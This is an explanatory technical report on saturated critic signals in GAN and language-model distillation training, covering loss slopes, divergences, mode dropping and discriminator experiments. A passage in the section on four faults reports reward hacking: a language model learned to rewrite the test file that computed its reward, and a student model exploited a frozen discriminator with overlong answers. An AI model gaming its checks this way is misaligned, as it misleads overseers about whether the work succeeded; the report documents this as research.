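# Saturated Critic Signals in Adversarial and Preference-Based Training

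## What it means for a critic's signal to saturate

Many machine-learning methods train one model, the generator, using scores from another, the critic. The generator produces outputs such as pictures, answers or stories, and training changes it so that its outputs score higher. Many methods also keep training the critic at the same time. This relies on the scores containing some information about which changes would improve the generator. When the critic separates good outputs from the generator's outputs too easily, that information can shrink to almost nothing. Researchers then say that the signal has saturated, though they use the word for several different faults.

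The classic image case is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator to turn random noise into pictures, such as handwritten digits. Their critic was a discriminator, a network that outputs the probability D that a picture came from the real collection and not from the generator. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. Training alternates between making the discriminator better at telling real digits from generated ones and changing the generator so that D rises on its digits.

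*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar setup for language models, in which a small open model, the student, learns to imitate GPT-5-Chat, a proprietary teacher model whose text is all that is available. The student is the generator. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an extra output that gives a single score for a prompt and its answer. It learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's, while the student learns to raise the scores of its own answers.

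In this report, "critic" always means the model whose scores or verdicts train the generator. In reinforcement learning, the word means a value function, a network that predicts how much reward is still to come from an unfinished output. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses it in that sense when it describes a training method that omits "the critic model" but keeps the model that scores finished answers.

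### Scores, margins and the slope of a loss

A loss is a number that training is meant to lower. Its gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight in the network, that measure how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. In the simplest form of training, each weight moves in proportion to its slope, so a weight with a slope near zero hardly moves, however bad the output is.

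The critic gives each output a raw score, which can be any real number. Many methods turn the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a large positive score becomes nearly 1, and a large negative score becomes nearly 0. The curve is steepest at a score of 0, where its slope is 1/4, and flattens at both ends.

Other critics learn from pairs, in which one output is the preferred one: the answer a person chose, say, or the teacher's answer. The margin is the preferred output's score minus the other's. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual loss from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Give each item a positive strength p, and let the chance that item i beats item j be p_i/(p_i + p_j). Write each strength as e raised to a score, and that chance becomes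 σ(score_i − score_j), the sigmoid of the margin. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the critic gives to the right order:

loss = −log σ(margin)

Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference enters.

The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), which equals σ(−m). The loss therefore falls at the rate σ(−m) as the margin m grows.

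| Margin | Probability of the right order | Loss | Size of the slope, σ(−margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The slope is about 200 times smaller at a margin of 6 than at 0, while for a pair in the wrong order it stays between 0.5 and 1. The small slope suits the critic's own training, since a pair that the critic already ranks correctly by a wide margin needs little further correction. It becomes a problem when the generator's gradient is multiplied by the same small slope.

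### Two routes from the critic to the generator

With images, the gradient can run backwards through the critic itself. A picture is a list of pixel values, each of which can change by a tiny amount, so the critic has a slope with respect to every pixel. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, then multiplies three factors:

1. the slope of the generator's loss with respect to the score;
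2. the slope of the score with respect to the pixels;
3. the slope of the pixels with respect to the generator's weights.

If either of the first two is zero, no gradient reaches the generator. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026), a paper on adversarial image training, gives the same condition: the generated sample receives a gradient whenever the gradient from the loss and the discriminator's slope with respect to that sample are both non-zero. A missing gradient can therefore come from either the loss or the discriminator.

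Text closes this route. A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of one) after another, and there is no slightly changed version of a drawn token through which a slope could pass. Ye and colleagues therefore treat the discriminator's score as a reward and use a policy gradient, which needs no slope through the critic at all. The generator, now called the policy, writes an answer and the critic scores it. The update then moves the weights in the direction that makes that answer more probable, multiplied by how good the answer was:

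update ∝ (score − baseline) × gradient of log π(answer)

Here π(answer) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer. The update makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and answers that score below it less likely. The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the answer. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged. For the same reason, adding 100 to every score would not change the average update, which depends only on differences in score between the policy's own samples.

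Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method in the DeepSeek report, takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt. The advantage of answer i, the number that multiplies its update, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_1 to r_G are the scores of the G answers and std is their standard deviation. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 0 and four student answers score −7, −6, −6 and −5. The margins run from 5 to 7, and the critic has almost nothing left to learn from these pairs. The student still gets advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The teacher's score does not appear in the formula, so the wide gap between teacher and student costs the student nothing.

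That holds because Ye and colleagues use the raw score as the reward. If the reward includes the sigmoid, saturation shrinks the policy gradient too. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on tasks with a checkable answer and multiplies the result of the check (1 or 0) by the discriminator's probability that a human wrote the output. It also leaves out the division by the standard deviation. A sigmoid turns the same four scores into 0.0009, 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.0067, so without the division the largest advantage is below 0.004. The difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect answer also shrinks with the discriminator's probability, because that probability multiplies the result of the check.

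Dividing by the standard deviation restores the size of the update, but Lambert points out that it also gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers barely differ in score. If these small differences in a learned critic's scores are mostly noise, the division enlarges the noise too.

### Four faults

Loss saturation, in the strict sense, means that the generator's loss has almost no slope at the scores the critic now gives. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this with their first generator loss, the minimax loss, early in training, when the samples are poor and the discriminator rejects them with high confidence. In the logs, D on generated samples stays near 0, the generator's loss plateaus, and the norm of the generator's gradient collapses. Few training scripts print the slope of the raw score with respect to the pixels by default, but it helps locate the problem. If that slope is not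 close to zero, the critic still provides a direction for the generator and the loss is suppressing it, so a different loss can restore it. For text with a sigmoid inside the reward, the equivalent sign is a group of rewards that are all close to 0 even though their raw scores are well spread.

A flat critic is different because the score itself hardly changes when the output changes. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains that, in images, small changes to the generator's weights barely move the discriminator's output, so gradients are small and learning is extremely slow. The slope of the score with respect to the pixels is near zero whichever loss is used. In text, the sign is a standard deviation near zero within each group of scores, whatever their average. The critic's accuracy helps to find the cause. If accuracy is near 100%, the critic has cleanly separated real from generated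 outputs, but its score doesn't show how to make generated outputs more like real ones. If accuracy is near 50%, the generator may have succeeded, since a perfect generator leaves the best possible discriminator at D = ½ everywhere, or it may be producing only a narrow range of convincing outputs. In an example from the same textbook, a generator produces only convincing 8s, the discriminator gives them 0.5, and training stalls without the other nine digits ever appearing.

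The two faults are easy to confuse when a log records only D. The slope of D is the slope of the sigmoid times the slope of the score, so D can look flat either because the score is flat or because it is far out on the sigmoid's tail. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that when real and generated images occupy separate regions, there is a perfect discriminator whose slope is zero throughout both. The theorem concerns D, after the sigmoid. A real network with finite scores never quite reaches that ideal, and the slope of its raw score has to be measured.

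Sometimes the critic itself stops learning because its loss is close to zero. The table above shows this for pairs. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for a discriminator that judges outputs one at a time, behaves the same way. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs, it flattens only once the classifier already has the right answer. In the logs, this appears as critic loss near 0, accuracy near 1 and a tiny critic gradient.

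This alone need not hurt the generator. In *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), where one language model both writes and scores, real and generated text at first got average scores of 0.992 and 0.985. After training on the discrimination task, the model could easily tell them apart. The generated samples still differed in score among themselves, and standardizing those scores within each batch kept the generator's updates effective. Damani and colleagues deliberately limit their discriminator's training, updating it only when its accuracy on the latest batch falls below 0.8, to keep it from getting too strong for the generator. *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025), which trains a fast text generator against a discriminator, only monitors the discriminator's accuracy and reports that it stayed "in a non-saturated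 regime". An idle critic that still receives updates can also recover once the generator's outputs begin to score close to the real ones, because the margins shrink and the slope returns.

A frozen critic can't be repaired this way, which leads to the last fault, a strong signal in the wrong direction. This is usually called reward hacking, where the generator raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Ye and colleagues froze their discriminator after training it on the student's early outputs. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far from the teacher's style. When they kept training the discriminator, the student stayed stable for thousands of steps.

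The ordinary logs look normal here, with reward climbing and gradients a normal size. The fault shows only when the reward is compared with an outside measure, such as a second judge, a held-out test or plain answer length. Damani and colleagues made such a comparison in an arithmetic task where the model returns its solution along with the file that tests it. They computed the training reward with the model's copy of the test file and the true reward with the original. In ordinary reinforcement learning on the training reward, the model learned to rewrite the test. The gap between the two rewards stayed above 96 percentage points in every variant that began with fine-tuning on demonstrations from another language model, o4-mini, whether or not a penalty held the model near its starting point. Adding the discriminator reduced the gap to 1 point. The scorer that failed was a script and not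 a learned critic, but an engineer would look for the same growing gap between the training reward and an outside measure in either case.

### Better judges that train worse

Arjovsky and Bottou began their paper by observing that the updates to a GAN's generator often get worse as the discriminator improves. This was a problem for the theory, which recommends training the discriminator as close to its optimum as possible before each generator step. They added that this tended to happen even with the replacement loss that Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed to prevent saturation, so a flat loss cannot be the whole explanation.

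A similar effect appears in text generation. When Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator instead of one its own size, the student's rating on their main test fell from 48.9 to 47.8. With a 14-billion-parameter discriminator, a 7-billion-parameter student's rating fell only from 50.8 to 50.5. They attribute the drops to an imbalance between the two models. The differences are small, and final ratings cannot show which fault caused them or whether the larger discriminators were more accurate.

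A reward model is a critic that scores a language model's answers for quality, usually after training on human comparisons. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can still train a policy far more slowly than a much less accurate one. This can happen when its reward variance is low, meaning that its scores barely differ among the answers the policy is likely to write. Accuracy measures how many pairs are in the right order, regardless of how far apart their scores are. A critic can therefore do very well on a benchmark by scoring every excellent answer far above every mediocre one, while giving nearly equal scores to the answers of a policy that so far writes only mediocre ones.

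## The 2014 GAN loss and its non-saturating replacement

Goodfellow and colleagues defined GAN training as a game over one number, the value V. Training the discriminator raises V, and training the generator lowers it:

V(D, G) = mean of log D(x) over real data x + mean of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random noise z

Here G(z) is the sample the generator makes from the noise z. V is at most 0, and it equals 0 only when D is 1 on all real data and 0 on all generated samples. The generator affects only the second term of V, so its loss in this game is log(1 − D), the minimax loss.

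### The best possible discriminator

Let p(x) be the density of real data at x, roughly how often real data fall near x, and let q(x) be the density of generated samples. Suppose the discriminator could take any value at each x, independently of its values elsewhere. Each x then contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to V. The slope of this contribution in D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero at

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

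If generated samples are three times as common as real ones near x, the best value is 1/4. D is the sigmoid of the score s, so s = log(D/(1 − D)), and the optimal score is the logarithm of the density ratio:

s*(x) = log p(x) − log q(x)

Putting D* back into V gives

V(D*, G) = −log 4 + KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2

KL(p‖m) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the mean of log(p/m) over samples from p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is half the sum of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m), so V(D*, G) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p, q). The generator therefore minimises the JSD when the discriminator is optimal. The JSD is zero when q = p, and D* is then ½ everywhere.

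Each generator update treats the discriminator as fixed, although D* would shift as q changes. This does not affect the gradient, because D* maximizes V and a small change in D there has no first-order effect on V. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that q converges to p if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the updates change q directly. In practice, training changes a network's weights instead, and their experiments took one discriminator step per generator step.

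The JSD also has a ceiling of log 2, about 0.69, which it reaches when p and q do not overlap. Near the ceiling, moving the generated samples slightly closer to the real data barely lowers the JSD. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, conclude that if a strong discriminator gives a weak gradient, the divergence itself is the cause. Training the discriminator better only brings the generator's gradient closer to the true gradient of the JSD, which is tiny near the ceiling.

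### The slopes of the two generator losses

Both generator losses depend on a sample only through its score. Since D = σ(s), their slopes with respect to the score are

- minimax loss, log(1 − D): −σ(s)
- non-saturating loss, −log D: −(1 − σ(s))

Both slopes are negative, so both losses fall as the score rises. Their sizes run in opposite directions.

| Score s | Size of minimax slope (equal to D) | Size of non-saturating slope |
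|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The blog post *Gradients of GAN Objectives* interprets these slopes as weights on the generated samples. The minimax loss gives the most weight to samples that the discriminator already accepts as real, while the non-saturating loss gives the most weight to those it correctly rejects. The non-saturating loss's slope fades only once a sample scores like real data.

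Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes the change as flipping a label. In the minimax game, the discriminator minimises a cross-entropy and the generator maximises the same cross-entropy, which is flat when the discriminator is winning. With the replacement, the generator minimises its own cross-entropy, in which its samples are labelled "real". The tutorial calls the motive heuristic, since the aim is to give each player a strong gradient while it is losing. The two losses no longer sum to zero, so V no longer describes the whole game.

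### Two Gaussians four units apart

Let the real data follow N(0, 1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the generated data follow N(4, 1). The optimal score is the difference between the logarithms of the two densities:

s(x) = −x²/2 + (x − 4)²/2 = 8 − 4x

At x = 4, the centre of the generated data, the score is −8. Its slope in x is −4, there and everywhere else. Multiplying each loss's slope by −4 gives the gradient for a sample at that point:

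- minimax: σ(−8) × 4 ≈ 0.0013
- non-saturating: (1 − σ(−8)) × 4 ≈ 4.0

Both gradients are positive, so gradient descent moves the sample left, towards the real data, under either loss. The non-saturating loss gives a gradient about 3,000 times as large. The critic's signal has a clear direction in both cases, but the minimax loss multiplies it by 0.0003. If the generated data start at N(8, 1) instead, the gradient at their centre is about 10⁻¹³ under the minimax loss and 8 under the non-saturating loss.

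At x = 4, D is 0.0003 and its slope is −0.0013, so D looks flat although the score is steep. The derivative of −log D divides the slope of D by D itself, which recovers the magnitude of the score's slope, about 4.

The minimax loss does less badly when its gradient is averaged over all the generated samples. If the generator can only shift all its samples together, the mean gradient is about 0.14 under the minimax loss and 3.9 under the non-saturating loss. But about 96% of that 0.14 comes from the 16% of samples below x = 3, which are nearest the real data, and the samples farthest from it contribute almost nothing.

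The example generalises, as Yi, Zhu and Liu (2023) show in *MonoFlow*. When the discriminator is optimal, the gradient of log p − log q sets the direction in which each sample moves, and the generator's loss only rescales the step. They prove that q still reaches p under any loss that falls strictly as the score rises, provided that samples can move freely and the discriminator stays optimal. They also trained face generators on the raw score and on its inverse hyperbolic sine, and both worked. The theorem does not bound how long q takes to reach p, so it is compatible with a minimax generator whose samples hardly move.

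### Learning where the divergence has no slope

In *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, including Goodfellow, argued that some criticisms of the "standard" GAN apply only to the minimax loss. The 2014 paper's experiments used −log D as the generator loss, as did most later implementations. Fedus and colleagues redrew a plot from the paper that introduced Wasserstein GANs, which shows an optimal discriminator for two separated Gaussians, one real and one generated. The discriminator is almost flat across the generated Gaussian, which leaves the minimax loss with almost no gradient there. When they plotted both generator losses, −log D was steep in the same region, so changing the loss was enough to fix the problem.

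The second test by Fedus and colleagues challenges the theory more strongly. Real data lie along a line in a high-dimensional space, and the generator starts on a parallel line. The lines share no points, so the JSD is log 2 however far apart they are, and gradient descent on the JSD would not move the generator. They trained a generator that could shift and rotate its line, using a discriminator with one hidden layer. Each run lasted 200,000 generator steps, with five discriminator updates per step. Under the non-saturating loss, the generated line moved onto the real one.

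They conclude that a GAN can reach the end point described by the JSD by many routes, without reducing a divergence at every step. One reason they give is that GAN losses work with samples, while the JSD compares densities, which do not overlap in this case. *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues, 2021) may complete the explanation. Earlier analyses ignored the discriminator's architecture, which left its gradients ill-defined. An ideal discriminator may take any value in the gap between the two lines, but a real network has to connect its low scores on one line to its high scores on the other, which gives the generated samples a gradient to follow.

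Fedus and colleagues say that one success is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, but it doesn't make the method reliable. In their experiments, the fit got worse as they added dimensions without changing the learning rate. It was also worse with 100 discriminator updates per generator step than with one, five or ten. When the generator had more random inputs than the task needed and started from a poor position, it sometimes collapsed onto a small part of the line. Adding a gradient penalty stabilised training in that case.

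### The divergence behind the new loss

Shannon and colleagues showed that the non-saturating loss does follow a divergence, only a different one. With an optimal discriminator, it approximately minimises

KL(m‖p), where m = (p + q)/2

The reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p), puts the generated distribution q first. Replacing q with the mixture m softens the divergence, so the result is called the softened reverse KL.

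With D* held fixed, the generator's loss at x is −log D* = log((p + q)/p). The divergence 2 KL(m‖p) is the integral of (p + q) log((p + q)/2p), and increasing q slightly at x changes it at the rate log((p + q)/2p) + 1. This rate differs from −log D* only by a constant. The constant has no effect because q must still integrate to 1, so the generator's loss and 2 KL(m‖p) have the same gradient.

Arjovsky and Bottou had already derived the same objective as KL(q‖p) − 2 JSD. They saw the minus sign as a likely fault because the JSD term, on its own, pushes the two distributions apart. Shannon and colleagues rearranged the expression into 2 KL(m‖p). This is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so the objective as a whole does not push them apart.

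They checked the result on a problem small enough to plot. The data came from an equal mixture of two Gaussians, one narrow and one wide, and the generator could produce only a single Gaussian, so it could not match the data exactly. Minimax training settled near the minimum of the JSD, while non-saturating training settled near the minimum of the softened reverse KL, which is a different Gaussian. The 2014 paper had claimed that both losses lead to the same fixed point. That is true when the generator can reproduce the data exactly, but this test shows that it fails otherwise.

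The difference arises because all samples share the network's weights, so each update sums their gradients. Each sample's gradient points in the same direction under both losses, as in *MonoFlow*, but the non-saturating loss multiplies it by a further (1 − D)/D, which is q/p at the optimum. This reweighting changes the direction of the sum.

This result answers half of the case made by Fedus and colleagues. For the separated Gaussians, the strong gradient is the gradient of the softened reverse KL, which has no upper bound, so that example is not evidence against the divergence view. The result does not cover the parallel lines, because Shannon and colleagues assume that both densities are positive everywhere. On lines that never meet, the softened reverse KL is infinite at every distance, so it has no more usable slope than the JSD, yet the generator still learned.

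### Dropped modes

A mode is a cluster in the data, such as one of the ten digits. Generators often leave some modes out, and the softened reverse KL may explain why. Two simple mistakes illustrate this explanation. In the first, the data form two equal, separate clusters and the generator reproduces only one. In the second, the data form one cluster and the generator reproduces it with half of its samples but puts the other half where there are no real data.

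| Divergence | Generator misses half the data | Half the samples are unlike any data |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q), used in maximum likelihood | infinite | 0.69 |
| JSD | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Reverse KL, KL(q‖p) | 0.69 | infinite |
| Softened reverse KL, KL(m‖p) | 0.13 | infinite |

The JSD penalises missing data and implausible samples equally. The softened reverse KL penalises missing data very little, but its penalty for implausible samples has no upper limit, so minimising it should favour convincing images with too little variety. Shannon and colleagues think this helps explain why non-saturating GANs so often produce such images.

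*FVGen* (2025), a method for speeding up a video generator, deliberately uses a softened reverse KL and states that it penalises dropped modes more than the ordinary reverse KL does. Under the definition of Shannon and colleagues, it penalises them less. They multiply the softened version by 4 so that the two divergences agree for small errors. On that scale, the penalty for missing half the data is 0.52, compared with 0.69 for the reverse KL.

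The choice of divergence probably doesn't fully explain why GANs produce few modes. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* notes that GANs still produced only a few modes when trained to approximate maximum likelihood, which most heavily penalises failing to cover the data. It also notes that the reverse KL favours covering as many modes as the generator has capacity for, while GANs in practice often cover fewer. The tutorial attributes this to a defect in the training procedure.

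The two-cluster example contains such a defect. Inside the cluster that the generator reproduces, q is exactly twice p, so the optimal score is flat at log ½ and changing the generator's loss cannot help. The discriminator would give high scores to the missing cluster, but the generator has no samples there to receive a gradient.

Shannon and colleagues found something similar in a generator of handwritten digits that produced only 1s. Its discriminator scored real images of the other nine digits as almost never generated, but training still did not bring those digits back. That generator used the reverse KL rather than the non-saturating loss, though the two treat missing data in much the same way. StyleGAN, a face generator trained with the non-saturating loss and a gradient penalty, did better in the same study. Its discriminator could easily tell most real faces from generated ones, but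 the scores showed no separate peak that would indicate a dropped mode.

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, trained small GANs on a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. With the classic GAN loss and a gradient penalty on real images alone, training diverged. Adding a penalty on generated images made training stable, but the generator covered only 693 of the 1,000 kinds, so stability evidently does not ensure full coverage.

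### What the new loss leaves unsolved

The replacement changes only the slope of the loss with respect to the critic's score, so it doesn't help when the score barely changes with the generated sample. If the score's slope with respect to the sample is large and erratic, the non-saturating loss passes it to the generator at nearly full strength, whereas the minimax loss would have shrunk it.

Arjovsky and Bottou proved a version of this second problem. The gradient of −log D divides the slope of D by D, and both are close to zero on generated samples when the discriminator is nearly perfect. If their random errors are independent, the ratio has infinite variance and no average direction. Arjovsky and Bottou conceded that independence is too strong an assumption, and it cannot hold for a discriminator that ends in a sigmoid, because the slope of D then contains D as a factor and the division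 cancels it. This leaves (1 − D) times the slope of the pre-sigmoid score, so large, erratic updates have to come from that slope, which gradient penalties act on directly. In practice, Arjovsky and Bottou did measure large, noisy gradients under −log D.

The non-saturating loss also does not help training converge. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) studies a GAN whose generator and discriminator have one parameter each. The real data are all at 0, the generator outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator's score is ψ times its input. The solution is θ = ψ = 0. Near it, each parameter changes at a rate proportional to the other, with opposite signs, so to first order the pair circles the solution without approaching it. The minimax loss gives the same circle because both losses have a slope of ½ at a score of 0.

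The non-saturating loss is also an unreliable measure of training progress. Shannon and colleagues warn that the average of −log D may not fall even when training goes well, because it corresponds to only one of the two terms in the estimate of the divergence. They recommend using the discriminator's scores to estimate the softened reverse KL, and plotting it alongside the ordinary KL to reveal missing modes.

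## Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment with a frozen generator

Arjovsky and Bottou tested how a near-optimal discriminator affects the generator. They froze image generators at several stages of training, trained a new discriminator against each one, and measured the gradient the generator would have received. Their theory predicted that this gradient would vanish under the minimax loss because of where images lie in pixel space.

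### Thin surfaces in pixel space

A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of 150,528 numbers, so it is one point in a space with that many dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like static. Photographs vary in far fewer ways. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that the pictures in ImageNet, a large photo collection, have an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43, which is roughly the number of independent ways to change a photograph slightly and still have a photograph. Real images would then lie on a thin, curved surface in pixel space, like a sheet of paper in a room.

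Arjovsky and Bottou proved that generated images also lie on thin surfaces. A generator that takes 100 random numbers as input can only produce images on surfaces of at most 100 dimensions, which have zero volume in pixel space. The proof requires the generator to be a neural network with standard layers, because some other functions can map a line onto an entire square.

Two such surfaces are unlikely to share much. Two sheets of paper in a room can cross, but only along a line, which has no area, so a random point on either sheet almost never falls on it. If the sheets lay flat against each other, the smallest random shift would separate them or make them cross at an angle. Arjovsky and Bottou proved the equivalent for surfaces of any dimension. When the two surfaces' dimensions add up to less than the dimension of the space, randomly shifted surfaces miss each other completely. Here the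 dimensions are 43 and 100, which add up to far less than the space's 150,528. Training does not shift the generator at random, though, so the proof makes a perfect match implausible but not impossible.

The support of a distribution is the region where its samples can fall. Supports that share no points are disjoint.

### A perfect discriminator with no slope

If the real and generated supports are disjoint, closed and bounded, their nearest points are some positive distance δ apart. A discriminator D can then equal 1 within δ/3 of the real support, equal 0 within δ/3 of the generated support, and change smoothly in between. This discriminator makes no mistakes, so it is optimal. Its slope is zero at every generated sample because D is constant around each one. If the supports are surfaces that cross, a similar construction works around almost every point on them.

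Every other perfect discriminator also has zero slope at the generated samples, wherever it is differentiable. D can't be negative, so a generated sample with D = 0 is at a minimum of D, and the slope of a differentiable function is zero at a minimum.

A trained network only comes close to the perfect discriminator D*. Let ε be a number such that, at every point, the error in D plus the size of the error in its slope is less than ε. Let M be an upper limit on how strongly the generated images respond to the generator's weights θ, as a root mean square over the random noise z. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the gradient of the minimax loss then satisfies

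‖∇_θ mean of log(1 − D(G(z)))‖ < M × ε/(1 − ε)

The gradient of log(1 − D) has the slope of D in its numerator and 1 − D in its denominator. On generated samples, D* and its slope are both 0, so the trained discriminator's slope is less than ε and its 1 − D is more than 1 − ε. This ratio is multiplied by how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters, which is at most M. The gradient is therefore below about 0.01M when ε = 0.01 and below about 0.001M when ε = 0.001.

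The minimax loss approximates the JSD only when the discriminator is close to its optimum, but the loss's gradient vanishes there. The user therefore has to guess how much to train the discriminator.

A discriminator can be highly accurate without ε being small, because ε also bounds the slope of D. For example, a generated sample with a score of −7 has a D of 0.0009. If the score changes by 50 per unit of distance there, the slope of D is still about 0.046, and ε must be larger than that.

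Overlapping distributions behave differently, as the steadily sloping score for the two Gaussians showed. *ZeroDiff++* (2026), which uses a GAN to help classify kinds of objects not in the training data, notes that the optimal D lies strictly between 0 and 1 wherever both densities are positive, and concludes that discriminator gradients do not vanish. That conclusion is too strong in practice, because the Gaussians eight units apart also overlap everywhere, yet the minimax loss had almost no gradient.

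### What the discriminators did to the gradient

Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN, a convolutional image GAN, for 1, 10 and 25 epochs. At each stage they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch against it. The discriminator's error fell rapidly towards zero in all three cases, even after 25 epochs, when the generator's samples looked very good. Its accuracy sometimes reached 1 in fewer than 50 iterations.

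Arjovsky and Bottou tracked the norm of the generator's gradient under the minimax loss as the discriminator trained. It fell quickly, "in the best case" by a factor of 100,000 after 4,000 discriminator iterations. The generator had not changed, so the fall came entirely from changes in the discriminator.

They read the near-zero error as evidence of thin or disjoint supports, because an optimal discriminator's error can reach zero only when the JSD is at its maximum. Finite data provide another explanation. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that finite sets of real and generated images share no members, with probability 1, even if both come from the same distribution. A flexible enough discriminator can therefore separate the two sets perfectly by memorising the images. They trained a discriminator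 on samples from two Gaussians, which overlap everywhere, and its scores looked very different from the theoretical optimum. Using more samples did not fix this.

Memorising is a less convincing explanation for the first 50 iterations. If most of those batches contained new images, the discriminator must have found a difference that generalises, such as a texture that the generator always gets slightly wrong. Neither explanation requires the real images to lie on a thin surface, so the experiment supports the prediction about gradients better than the claim about geometry.

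### Large, erratic gradients under −log D

When Arjovsky and Bottou repeated the measurement with the non-saturating loss, the gradient norm grew quickly as the discriminator trained. The curves also became noisier, which indicates that the gradient's variance was rising. Both effects appeared at every stage of a stable DCGAN's training except after convergence. Updating the generator with these gradients made the samples visibly worse in every case.

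When the discriminator confidently rejects a sample, the minimax loss shrinks the gradient of the raw score, while −log D leaves its size nearly unchanged. The generator was frozen, so its response to its own weights stayed the same. The growth in the gradient under −log D therefore suggests that the raw score was getting steeper on generated samples, and that the minimax gradient collapsed because the loss saturated rather than because the critic was flat. The damage to the samples shows that a steep score isn't necessarily a useful one.

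Arjovsky and Bottou explained the erratic updates with their infinite-variance theorem. Its main assumptions are:

- The perfect-discriminator conditions hold, so D* and its slope are both zero on generated samples.
- The error in D at each point is Gaussian with mean zero, and is independent of the error at every other point.
- The error in the slope of D is also Gaussian with mean zero, independent from point to point, and independent of the error in D.

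Under these assumptions, D and its slope are both pure error. The ratio of two independent zero-mean Gaussians follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that its mean is undefined. The mean of many independent Cauchy values is as widely spread as a single value, so a larger batch would not give a better update. Clipping the updates to a maximum size would give them a mean, but by symmetry that mean would be zero.

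The assumptions don't describe a real network. Independent errors at neighbouring points would make D jump everywhere, but a network's output is continuous and its slope depends on its nearby values. Gaussian errors around zero would also make D negative half the time, leaving log D undefined. Arjovsky and Bottou measured the gradients because they doubted the independence assumption themselves, and their measurements are the better evidence.

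Thanh-Tung and colleagues describe a more realistic mechanism. If D is at least ε higher on every real image than on every generated one, where ε is now a fixed gap, then the average slope of D between a real image x and a generated image y is at least ε/‖x − y‖. With a gap of 0.5, this minimum is 0.05 when the images are 10 units apart and 5 when they are 0.1 apart. The slope can still be tiny at the two images, where the sigmoid is flat, but D must be at least that steep somewhere between them.

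If a generated sample lands in one of these steep places, its gradient can outweigh the rest of the batch. The generator then moves many samples in the same direction, towards one real image, so its output becomes less varied. This explains the size and irregularity of the updates without assuming independent errors. It doesn't obviously explain why the growth was absent after the DCGAN had converged, when generated images should be closest to real ones.

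### Adding noise to both kinds of sample

*Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution* (2016), a paper on sharpening low-resolution images, had already attributed GAN instability mainly to supports that do not overlap. As a remedy it proposed instance noise, which is random noise added to both the real and the generated images before they reach the discriminator. The noise would make it safe to train the discriminator to convergence at each step, and could be reduced as training went on.

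Arjovsky and Bottou worked out why adding noise should help. Suppose independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel. The density of noisy real images at a point x is then the average, over all real images y, of a Gaussian centred on y. This density is positive everywhere because a Gaussian is, and the same holds for noisy generated images. The two supports therefore overlap completely, and the optimal score is finite and smooth.

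Two flat, parallel surfaces one unit apart illustrate the effect of the noise level. If samples have the same distribution along both surfaces, the optimal score depends only on position across the gap, where noisy samples from the two surfaces follow N(0, σ²) and N(1, σ²). On the generated surface, the score is −1/(2σ²) and its slope has magnitude 1/σ².

| Noise σ | Score on the generated surface | Size of the score's slope | Minimax gradient | Non-saturating gradient |
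|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 4 | 0.48 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | −8 | 16 | 0.005 | 16 |
| 0.1 | −50 | 100 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 100 |

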